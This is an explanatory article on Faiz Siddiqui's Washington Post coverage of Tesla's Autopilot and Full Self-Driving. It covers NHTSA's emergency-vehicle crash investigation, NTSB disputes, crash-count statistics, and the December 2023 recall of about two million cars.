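# Faiz Siddiqui's coverage of federal investigations and recalls of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

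## The reporter, Tesla's systems and the safety agency

Faiz Siddiqui is a journalist who covered Tesla and Elon Musk's other businesses for The Washington Post. Much of his work concerned Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steer a car and control its speed under a human driver's supervision. He also covered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that polices defects in cars. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and people have argued since then about whether the recall worked.

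Siddiqui joined The Post as an intern in 2015 and spent about four years covering transportation for the Local desk, mostly the troubled Washington Metro. According to his editors' account in Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, he found documents that answered safety questions when Metro officials would not. He then moved to San Francisco to cover automation for the technology desk, on a beat that included Uber, Waymo and Tesla. The Post moved him to its business investigations team in February 2024. The staff memo, reproduced in *Siddiqui joins Washington Post biz investigations team* (Roush, 2024), credited him with revealing "deep flaws" in Autopilot and FSD. Because the memo is an employer's praise, it is better evidence of what he covered than of whether he was right.

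A year later he changed beats again, to the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting effort that Musk oversaw (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post tech reporter Siddiqui to cover DOGE*). His book, *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk*, came out in April 2025. In an interview for Nebraska Public Media's *UNL graduate publishes book about Elon Musk's life and career* (2025), Siddiqui said Musk makes "gigantic bets" with his companies, including one on self-driving. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews highlighted the book's account of the harm caused by that bet, including the deaths of drivers and a pedestrian.

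### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Autopilot is the driver-assistance package that Tesla long sold as standard equipment. Its two parts are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) costs extra and also handles city streets, where it stops at lights, makes turns and follows a route to a destination. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October 2026, but Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* that the count includes people who bought the package outright.

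Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a customer's car still needs a driver who watches the road. Tesla now aims to drop that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, but only for owners who add their cars to its Robotaxi ride service, which runs inside fixed zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

Both packages are Level 2 systems because they need a driver. The scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road and stays responsible. The level depends on who does which job, not on how well the software drives, so FSD can do far more than Autopilot and still be Level 2. A company that wants to move beyond Level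 2 has to take over watching the road, and with it much of the blame when something goes wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7389* (2026), a bill from February 2026, would count only Levels 3 to 5 as an "automated driving system", which excludes every Tesla that still needs a supervising driver.

Two more terms often appear in the agency's files. The operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as divided highways with clear lane markings in decent weather. A manufacturer can enforce those limits in software, so that the feature won't switch on elsewhere, or describe them in the manual and trust the driver to comply. Driver monitoring means the sensors and alerts used to check whether the driver is paying attention. When NHTSA opened its 2021 investigation, it classed Autopilot as Level 2 and proposed to examine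 both matters, as Ashleigh Krick explained on the law firm Babst Calland's blog. The agency described the second as how Tesla's technology would "monitor, assist, and enforce" the driver's engagement.

Tesla at first relied on the steering wheel to check that drivers were paying attention. A sensor measures torque, the slight twisting force of a hand resting on the rim. If it detects none for a while, a message on the screen tells the driver to apply some. Chimes follow, and a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings loses Autosteer for the rest of the trip. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers discovered that a weight hung from the rim would also work. In 2021 Tesla began to use the cabin camera as well, which sits above the rear-view mirror and can detect when a driver looks away from the road. The camera measures attention more directly, but some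 older Teslas lack one, and darkness or sunglasses can interfere with it. In FSD the camera has since become the main check, with torque as the fallback.

### Federal law and cars already on sale

No federal official approved Autopilot before Tesla sold it, because US law does not require such approval. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags. A company needs permission in advance only if its new vehicle does not comply, in which case it must petition for a temporary exemption, according to an NHTSA release. The agency checks compliance later by buying cars from dealers and testing them, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. This system gave NHTSA little control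 over Autopilot because, when it opened the 2021 investigation, no federal standard prescribed how a lane-keeping system should behave or how closely it should monitor the driver.

*Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's booklet for car owners, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Its examples are mostly mechanical, such as steering parts that snap and accelerators that stick, and it does not count a broken air conditioner as a safety defect.

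Autopilot does not fit easily on that list. In many of the disputed crashes, no part had broken or jammed. The system was on, the driver was not watching, and the car hit something that an attentive driver would have seen. Tesla says the driver is responsible and has agreed to be. But the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety covers risks arising from a car's "design, construction, or performance", so the agency can argue that a design is defective if it lulls drivers into inattention and then fails to detect it. This argument depends on foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that a manufacturer could expect and so may have to guard against. Most of the later disputes were about how far a company must go to guard against such misuse, which is a matter of judgment.

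### One complaint, from first report to recall query

Suppose a driver is on a highway at dusk with Autosteer on, and a tow truck is stopped half in the lane. The car does not slow down, the driver brakes late, and the car hits the truck. An air bag goes off, but nobody is badly hurt. That evening the driver files a complaint on NHTSA's website.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation received 75,267 complaints in 2019 and opened 37 new investigations that year, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Staff who follow each manufacturer read its complaints daily and look for similar ones. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Investigators use a grid that ranks a hazard by how often it occurs, how badly it can hurt people and whether a typical driver would notice the fault in time. In the office's generic version,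 a potentially fatal fault that gives no warning is rated red at every frequency but the lowest. If the driver could reasonably detect it, the same fault is rated green at the two lowest frequencies. Autopilot would probably be hard to rate on this grid, because a driver looking through the windshield can see a tow truck but may get no warning that the software will fail to react to it.

The agency might also learn of this crash from Tesla. The U.S. Code (2017) lets it require reports "by general or special order" and have them made under oath. In June 2021 NHTSA used this power to issue the Standing General Order, which makes companies report crashes involving automated-driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. For Level 2, the order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, if the crash was serious enough, such as one in which an air bag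 deployed. The window is deliberately wide so that a crash must still be reported if the system shuts off a moment before impact. NHTSA relaxed some of the order's terms in 2025.

The reports help identify crashes but are a poor basis for comparing companies. They don't include miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Tesla's count also tends to be inflated relative to those of some other manufacturers, because its cars send data back to the company, while those manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

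If enough similar cases turn up, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. It publishes a short statement of what it is investigating and sends the manufacturer an information request letter. For the tow-truck crash, Tesla would have to hand over similar complaints, crash and injury claims, technical documents on how the system detects stopped vehicles, and a history of changes to it. Tesla could also argue its side. A manufacturer that ignores the letter can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The agency can also summon witnesses and records. The agency tries to finish this stage within eight months.

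The agency may then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 18 months and involves more work under the same legal powers. Investigators can send further letters to the manufacturer and "peer" letters to its competitors. In this case, they would use the peer letters to find out whether other companies' lane-keeping systems also run into tow trucks. They can also test cars at the agency's research center in Ohio, commission surveys and send specialists to examine individual crashes.

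If the investigators are convinced there is a defect and Tesla still won't act, they present the evidence to a panel of experts from across the agency. If the panel agrees, the office sends a recall request letter, which is not binding. To compel a recall, the government has to follow the steps in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. It must make an initial decision, publish it with the evidence, and hear from the manufacturer and anyone else with an interest before it can make a final decision and order the company to notify owners and fix the cars. The company can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof. During the lawsuit, the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* lets the government make the company tell owners about the dispute.

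Very few cases get that far. Usually the manufacturer files a defect report before then, and the recall begins. The report must describe the defect, the cars affected and the planned remedy, which is free to the owner. The company must notify owners within 60 days and then report on its progress for eight quarters. When the defect is in a steering part, it is hard to get owners to visit a dealer, since no federal law requires them to. Tesla can do an over-the-air recall, which repairs the car with a wireless software update. It is legally a recall, and it can reach nearly every car within weeks.

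A high completion rate means only that most of the cars have the new software. The agency can open a recall query to find out whether that software fixes the defect. If our driver's car took the update and then hit a second tow truck, the query would collect that sort of evidence. The agency can again demand information, this time about how the company chose its remedy and what has happened on the road since. A query can lead the company to recall more cars or change the fix. The agency again aims to finish in eight months.

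### "Voluntary" recalls, and the other safety agency

Companies and news reports often call a recall "voluntary" if no final order preceded it, which is true of nearly all recalls. NHTSA uses the term "influenced recall" for one that a company starts at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. "Voluntary" is also misleading because a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must by law report it within five working days. NHTSA counts those days from when the company knew or should have known, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its decision.

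Both sides have reasons to settle. The agency avoids having to prove in court that a design is unreasonably risky, which would be hard with a product like Autopilot. The company avoids an official finding against it and helps shape the remedy, and it can file the recall report while disputing the agency's analysis. If they settle, though, nobody rules on whether there was a defect or whether the remedy matches it, so people can keep arguing about both after the recall.

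According to a summary on the Tesla news site Teslarati, The Post reported that NHTSA officials had appealed to Musk's ego, and at times used threats, to get Tesla to comply. In his comment to the paper, Musk brought up its owner, Jeff Bezos, whose rocket company, Blue Origin, competes with Musk's SpaceX. That rivalry has no bearing on whether the officials did what The Post described.

A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also investigates Tesla crashes. Unlike NHTSA, it is independent of the Department of Transportation. It determines the probable cause of individual crashes and makes recommendations to companies, states and agencies, including NHTSA, but it cannot order a recall or make anyone follow its advice. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the back of a fire truck parked on a freeway in Culver City, California. The NTSB found that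 the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Autopilot had let the driver disengage from driving. Three and a half years later, NHTSA opened its own investigation and listed 11 crashes, of which this was the earliest.

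## Emergency-vehicle crashes and the growing crash count, 2021 to mid-2023

On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 765,000 Teslas from model years 2014 to 2021. The 11 crashes on its list had injured 17 people and killed one. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2021), states that most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Every car was using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control as it approached. The notice lists no owner complaints, because investigators had found the pattern in the crashes themselves.

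At the end of August, when the list of crashes had grown to 12, NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla its questions. Several concerned Autopilot's operational design domain, meaning the roads and weather in which Tesla told customers to use it. NHTSA asked what stopped drivers from using Autopilot elsewhere and, if it would switch on elsewhere, why Tesla had allowed that. It also asked how Tesla monitored drivers, including how long they could go without touching the wheel and what happened if they kept ignoring the warnings. Other questions covered how the software recognized an emergency scene, including details such as reflective vests and fire trucks parked at an angle.

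The questions about where Autopilot was designed to operate were especially relevant because drivers could then turn it on almost anywhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *Tesla Autopilot faces U.S. safety regulators scrutiny after crashes with emergency vehicles* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post story.

### Culver City, and what two drivers said

The NTSB had already used the car's data to reconstruct the Culver City crash almost second by second in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). The Tesla was following a larger vehicle in the carpool lane at about 21 mph when that vehicle moved right to get around the fire truck. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated toward the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The collision warning came half a second before impact. Automatic emergency braking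 never activated, and the car hit the truck at about 31 mph. Tesla had warned in the owner's manual that the system might not brake when the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a stationary one.

The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected his hands for only 78 seconds of that time. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but he got no warning because the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel in slow traffic. Tesla later cut that to two minutes. The NTSB said the causes included the driver's overreliance on Autopilot, the system's design, and his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

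The board had already raised the monitoring problem after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. It judged steering-wheel torque a poor measure of attention and asked six carmakers to develop something better. By August 2019, all of them except Tesla had replied. Tesla responded to the Culver City findings in a statement to Fortune (2019), saying that it had adjusted the timing of its warnings and that its data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it.

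The Post found two of the drivers on NHTSA's list. Robin Geoola, who hit the Culver City fire truck, remembered a shattered windshield and not knowing what had happened. He credited the Model S with saving his life and bought another in the same color, but one that couldn't run Autopilot. David Scott Key, an engineer, had hit a parked police car in Laguna Beach in May 2018 while looking at the trails where he liked to mountain bike. The police blamed his speed. Key still thought it "much, much safer" to be on Autopilot than to drive, though he accepted there would be accidents. His opinion is relevant to driver monitoring, because a driver who trusts the system that much has less reason to keep watching the road, but it is not evidence about crash rates.

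### An update without a recall

In late September 2021, about six weeks into the investigation, Tesla sent some of its cars an update meant to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed. On October 12, NHTSA (2021) reminded the company that a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with a wireless update must also file a recall notice. It asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

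Investigators also asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash on the list. Tesla would come close to conceding that the earlier software was defective if it said the update would have prevented some of the crashes, but otherwise the update would look irrelevant. An improvement doesn't prove that the old version posed an unreasonable risk, however. By treating the change as an ordinary update, Tesla avoided having to describe a defect in public.

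### The June 2022 upgrade

On June 8, 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, now covering 830,000 cars and 16 crashes. Investigators had removed Key's crash from the list because the police car was parked out of traffic with its lights off, and had added six other crashes, according to the upgrade notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022).

In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. Nine of the 11 had received no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on. So most of these drivers had done what Tesla's monitoring required. On average, Autopilot shut off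 less than a second before impact, which left the driver little time to react.

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Autopilot was designed for, so restricting it to highways would not have prevented any of them. Investigators also examined 191 crashes of all kinds and set aside 85 that had outside causes or too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who reacted too little or too late. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as ordinary roads, rain or ice.

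NHTSA concluded that driver misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable, though Tesla could read the figure for inattentive drivers as support for its own position. Krisher (2022) interviewed Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, for *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*. Smith thought the agency had come close to calling Tesla's method of checking attention a defect. But he doubted that a camera aimed at the driver's eyes would be a complete fix, because people can look straight ahead without taking in the road. The investigation led to the recall of December 2023.

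### Siddiqui's "mind games" story

While investigators were gathering this evidence, Siddiqui was asking former officials what it was like to regulate Musk. The Washington Post's *How auto regulators played mind games with Elon Musk* (2022), published that March, drew on about half a dozen former regulators, some of them anonymous. It opens with a 2016 phone call, after the fatal crash in Florida, in which NHTSA told Tesla that it was about to investigate Autopilot for the first time. An unnamed former safety official said Musk screamed, protested and threatened to sue. The regulators waited for Musk to cool down, and on a later call he agreed to cooperate.

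Bryan Thomas, NHTSA's spokesman at the time, described this scene on the record in a documentary covered by BNN Bloomberg (2022), saying that Musk shouted at the agency's general counsel. In BuzzFeed News' *Elon Musk Has Always Been At War With The Media*, a former Tesla employee described what seems to be the same call, with the same threat to sue, and added that Musk hung up.

Other anecdotes are harder to check. One former official told Siddiqui that Musk was reluctant to deal with a battery problem until NHTSA's staff asked whether he was unable to solve it, and that he had a solution the next day.

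The officials said they resorted to such tactics because fines did not influence Tesla. When NHTSA wrote about the emergency-light update, the maximum fine for failing to answer was $22,992 per violation per day, up to $114,954,525 for a related series of violations. A company with a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that limit. Former officials said the threat of fines generally worked on traditional carmakers but had not worked on a company as valuable as Tesla.

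Tesla had issued at least a dozen recalls in the six months before the story, but Siddiqui's reporting doesn't establish how much the psychology contributed. The former officials had some reason to credit it, since it made them look shrewd. Siddiqui also reported that NHTSA's staff had felt unable to press Tesla under the Trump administration, and that Tesla recalls multiplied after President Biden took office. TNW's *Elon Musk’s ego is making it hard for the NHTSA* (2022) likewise suggested that politics might explain the change as well as ego did. The crash reports that the agency began requiring in 2021 may also have contributed.

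Musk did not answer Siddiqui's specific questions. He sent his regards to the reporter's "puppetmaster", Bezos, and complained about the newspaper's paywall. The Blaze's *Elon Musk calls out WaPo for not publishing his full comment* recounted how he published the second email when the story came out and objected that The Post had not printed it in full. The missing lines were about the paywall and Bezos's yacht. He did not dispute the account of the 2016 call in either email.

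### Walter Huang's crash and the dispute with the NTSB

Musk had a similar confrontation with the NTSB in 2018. On March 23, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in California in a Model X with Autopilot on. *Musk's Fury Over a Tesla Investigation Foreshadowed His War on Washington*, an excerpt from Siddiqui's book, reconstructs the drive largely from the NTSB's files. On earlier trips, Huang's car had repeatedly veered toward the highway barrier it hit that day. This time he was playing a game on his phone and did not respond to several warnings. Autopilot followed a worn lane line into the gap between the highway and an exit. With no vehicle ahead, the car sped up toward its set speed of 75 mph, much as the Tesla in Culver City had two months earlier. Huang's car hit the concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and he died that afternoon.

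The NTSB lets a manufacturer join an investigation as a party. The manufacturer helps the board decode the car's data, which the board could not do alone in Tesla's case, and can see the evidence and comment on it. In return, the manufacturer may not release information about the crash on its own. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, explained these terms to Musk by phone on April 6, and Musk agreed. Within days, Tesla issued a statement saying the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention.

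On April 11 Sumwalt told Musk that Tesla had broken the agreement. By Sumwalt's account, Musk argued for 27 minutes that removing Tesla from the investigation would lead to deaths, because Autopilot saved more people than it killed, and he threatened to sue. Musk finally said he did not want Tesla to leave the investigation. Sumwalt replied that it was too late, and the line went dead.

Tesla disputed this account, saying it had withdrawn of its own accord. It accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety, and of releasing partial information while stopping Tesla from telling all the facts. The details of the call come from Sumwalt and Dennis Jones, the board's managing director, who listened on the speakerphone. Both witnesses are named, but they were on the same side and were speaking years later. The broken agreement is easier to establish because Tesla's statement was public.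 Tesla may well have been right that Huang was not watching the road. The NTSB objected that a company under investigation had announced the cause before the investigators had finished, and had left its own design out of the explanation.

### Phantom braking and the Full Self-Driving recall

In February 2022, Siddiqui and Jeremy Merrill also reported on Teslas that braked hard for hazards that were not there, which owners call phantom braking. According to the story's text in the AI Incident Database, NHTSA's complaint database showed 107 such complaints from owners in three months, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. The rise followed an October 2021 recall of a Full Self-Driving (FSD) version that triggered false emergency braking, and Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

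Publicity also affects complaint counts. In the two weeks after the story appeared, NHTSA received about 250 more complaints, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. Many of those owners had presumably already had the problem and only then learned where to report it. Later that month the agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22-002) of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By May it had 758 reports (NHTSA, 2022). It asked Tesla to state, for each incident, whether FSD had been on and how sharply the car had slowed.

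Siddiqui returned to the missing radar in March 2023 with a story on FSD's development. Former Tesla employees told him that Musk had insisted on removing the sensor over engineers' objections, and that crashes and near misses had increased afterward. A month earlier, Tesla had recalled nearly 363,000 cars with FSD, according to FOX6's *Tesla 'Autopilot' crashes and fatalities surge, despite Musk's claims*. The software could disobey traffic lights, stop signs and speed limits, and Tesla fixed it with a wireless update. This recall was separate from the emergency-vehicle investigation because it dealt with how the software drove rather than whether the driver was watching.

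### The count of 736 crashes

In June 2023 Siddiqui and Merrill published their best-known piece of data reporting, *17 fatalities, 736 crashes*, in The Washington Post. They used the reports that carmakers file under the Standing General Order to count crashes since 2019 in which a Tesla had been using driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 736 of 807 crashes across all carmakers, and for almost all of the deaths. Nearly two-thirds of its crashes had occurred in the previous year. Four of the 17 fatal crashes involved motorcycles and one involved an emergency vehicle.

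Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told the reporters that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set". She thought one likely cause was the wider release of FSD, which had gone from about 12,000 users to nearly 400,000 in little more than a year. The timing fits her explanation, but Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the software version in each report, so the reporters could not tell how many of the fatal crashes involved FSD and how many Autopilot.

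Her point about severity also has a problem. The order covers only crashes above a threshold of seriousness, so deaths will make up a larger share of them than of collisions in general. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on highways, where speeds are high. The high proportion of deaths is a reason to investigate, but the threshold and the highway speeds both raise it regardless of how well the software works.

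Some of the growth in the count may also come from late reporting. Officials counted three deaths when they first released figures in June 2022. A year later, 11 of the 17 fatal crashes dated from after May 2022, which leaves six from before then, twice the original number.

#### Why the count is not a risk rate

Crash counts without mileage can't show which carmaker's system crashes more often per mile. In an invented example, carmaker A reports 60 crashes and carmaker B reports 10, but A's customers drove 300 million miles with the system on and B's drove 20 million. A then had 0.2 crashes per million miles and B had 0.5, two and a half times A's rate. If B also learned of only half its crashes, because its cars do not send data back to the company, its true rate would be 1.0, five times A's. With different mileages, the same counts could make A the worse of the two.

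In the first data release, in June 2022, Tesla reported 273 of 392 crashes, Honda 90 and Subaru 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound* (2022). Tesla had about 830,000 cars with driver-assistance systems on the road and Honda about six million, according to Michigan Public (2022), so Tesla reported roughly 22 times as many crashes per car. That rate doesn't account for how often drivers use the systems or how completely each company reports crashes. Honda owners may seldom switch the system on, and Honda's reports are probably less complete.

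Even the crash totals are inconsistent. The Post's figures leave 71 crashes for all carmakers other than Tesla combined, fewer than Honda alone had reported a year earlier. Either companies or NHTSA had revised the reports in the meantime, or the Post's reporters filtered them differently.

In August 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles each car had driven with the system on, but The Post had no access to such data. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporters that Tesla's high crash count was a cause for concern, and that someone needed to find out whether it came from worse crashes or from many more miles on Autopilot. Musk defended Tesla by citing lower crash rates with Autopilot on, but outsiders could not test that claim without the mileage data. Autopilot is also used mainly on highways, which are simpler than the mix of roads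 in the comparison.

#### Involvement and cause

Companies must report a crash regardless of its cause, so the count can include a Tesla on Autopilot that another driver hit from behind. NHTSA told The Post that a report does not itself imply that the technology was to blame, and the agency's 2022 review supports this. Investigators had chosen 191 crashes partly because the information on them was good, but set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because they could not reach a firm assessment. The data can also miss relevant cases. For some reported crashes, including three fatal ones, the company did not know whether driver assistance was on.

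The crash that opens The Post's story would be hard to attribute to one cause even with full data. In March 2023 a Model Y, allegedly on Autopilot, hit 17-year-old Tillman Mitchell at 45 mph as he got off a school bus in North Carolina. The bus had its stop sign out and its red lights flashing. Mitchell survived with a broken neck and lasting memory problems. According to authorities, the driver had fixed weights to the steering wheel so that the car would detect hands on the wheel.

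## The December 2023 recall and the case that oversight was weak

On December 10, 2023, Siddiqui and other Washington Post journalists published an investigation of crashes on roads where Tesla had not designed Autopilot to work. They found about 40 fatal or serious crashes since 2016 in which a driver was using Autopilot, at least eight of them on such roads, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Owners Use Autopilot Where It's Not Designed To Work*. The reporters combined two federal databases with legal records and other public documents, according to passages that the forum account L4s reproduced in *Tesla drivers run Autopilot where it's not intended*. Two days after the story appeared, Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the United States.

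The reporters judged the use of Autosteer by Tesla's own manual, which said the feature was meant for controlled-access highways, which drivers enter and leave by ramps, with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. But drivers could turn it on elsewhere. Without mileage figures, eight crashes on such roads can't show how dangerous that was, but they do show that the manual did little to keep drivers from doing it. The Post examined a different weakness from the one that prompted the federal investigation, which concerned crashes on highways.

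### The Key Largo crash

The story opened with a 2019 crash in Florida. The New York Times had already reported on the crash in August 2021, according to Newser's *There Was Something Different About This Fatal Tesla Crash*, but The Post had obtained footage from the car's cameras and a police body camera.

On the evening of April 25, George McGee was driving his Model S from Boca Raton to a gated community near Key Largo. He was going to pick up his wife for a flight to a funeral and was on the phone with an airline, according to the Miami Herald's *Family of woman slain in 2019 Florida Keys crash blames Tesla autopilot*. He had Autopilot on as he drove down Card Sound Road, which has two lanes, no divider and, for most of its length, no lights. The road ends at a T intersection, where drivers have to stop and turn.

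The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, or about 70 according to the Post. Roughly 66 seconds before impact, a message on the screen warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car kept steering itself, and McGee then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

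The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing by the Tahoe. McGee's car hit the Tahoe and drove it into both of them. The impact threw Benavides Leon more than 80 feet into the woods, where rescuers took about ten minutes to find her body. Angulo survived with serious injuries.

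McGee told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. He pleaded no contest to careless driving, and a county judge fined him $1,000 plus costs. He testified that he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs, but had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

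In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already had one on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

It is hard to say whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without it, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without driver assistance. But reaching for the floor is a more obvious risk when the driver has to steer. McGee's record of Autopilot lockouts also suggests that Tesla's warnings had done little to change how he drove.

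### Tesla's reply and its crash rates

Tesla answered The Post on X on December 11 and later reposted the statement as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). It accused the newspaper of leaving out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and told police he expected to be responsible as the driver. The court's order supports Tesla about the accelerator. Pressing the pedal explains the car's speed and might explain why the car did not brake, but the two sides disputed whether it had disabled automatic emergency braking. It doesn't explain why Autopilot was available on Card Sound Road. Tesla had addressed that question after a fatal crash in 2018, when it told the NTSB that "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

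In the statement, Tesla also argued that Autopilot saves lives and that not offering it to more people would therefore be "morally indefensible." In the last quarter of 2022, Tesla recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot on and one for every 1.40 million miles without it. It put the 2021 figure for the United States as a whole at one crash per 652,000 miles.

By these numbers, a Tesla on Autopilot went 7.4 times as far between crashes as the average American car, and 3.5 times as far as a Tesla without Autopilot. But Teslas without Autopilot also went 2.1 times as far as the average car. That last gap must have causes other than Autopilot, probably newer cars with better safety equipment, different drivers and different ways of counting crashes.

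The ratio of 3.5 is a better comparison because both figures come from Teslas, but the two groups of miles come from different roads. In a hypothetical case where Autopilot has no effect on safety, every Tesla crashes once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on highways, Teslas crash once per 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and once per 1.3 million without it. Autopilot then looks 3.2 times as safe despite having no effect. If highways were only three times as safe as other roads, the same mix of miles would produce a ratio of 2.2. These percentages are invented, but Tesla's statement gave no breakdown by road that would rule them out. Drivers may also turn Autopilot off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so some of the hardest miles would be counted as miles without it.

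The comparison with the national average may also count different kinds of crashes on each side. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an air bag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a similar device fired, as NHTSA explained in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If Tesla's national figure includes all kinds of police-reported crashes, counting only those with air bags would raise it from 652,000 miles per crash to about 3.6 million, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from 7.4 times to 1.3. This correction is too large, because Tesla's count also includes crashes in which only a pretensioner fired, but it shows that the comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

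The Post had asked about roads with cross traffic, and a company-wide average can't show whether drivers are safer with Autopilot there. Tesla did say that the system, "when used properly", brings benefits on every class of road, but that phrase excludes drivers like McGee, and the dispute was largely about them. None of this proves that Autopilot is dangerous, and it may well help attentive drivers on highways.

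### The recall

Tesla's recall covered 2,031,220 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars, some built as early as October 2012. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company said the defect was that, in certain circumstances, the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent a driver from misusing it. Tesla added that it did not concur with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

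NHTSA was blunter when it closed the case in April 2024. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it did, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. NHTSA thus held the design partly responsible for the misuse that Tesla's version emphasized.

The agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It excluded 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The excluded group also included 75 crashes involving the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD).

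In 211 of the other 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In another 111 crashes, the driver had turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without meaning to, while cruise control kept the car moving. The last 145 were skids on wet or slippery roads.

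NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". One difference was that when a driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which could discourage the driver from helping to steer. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their lane centering and then resumed it.

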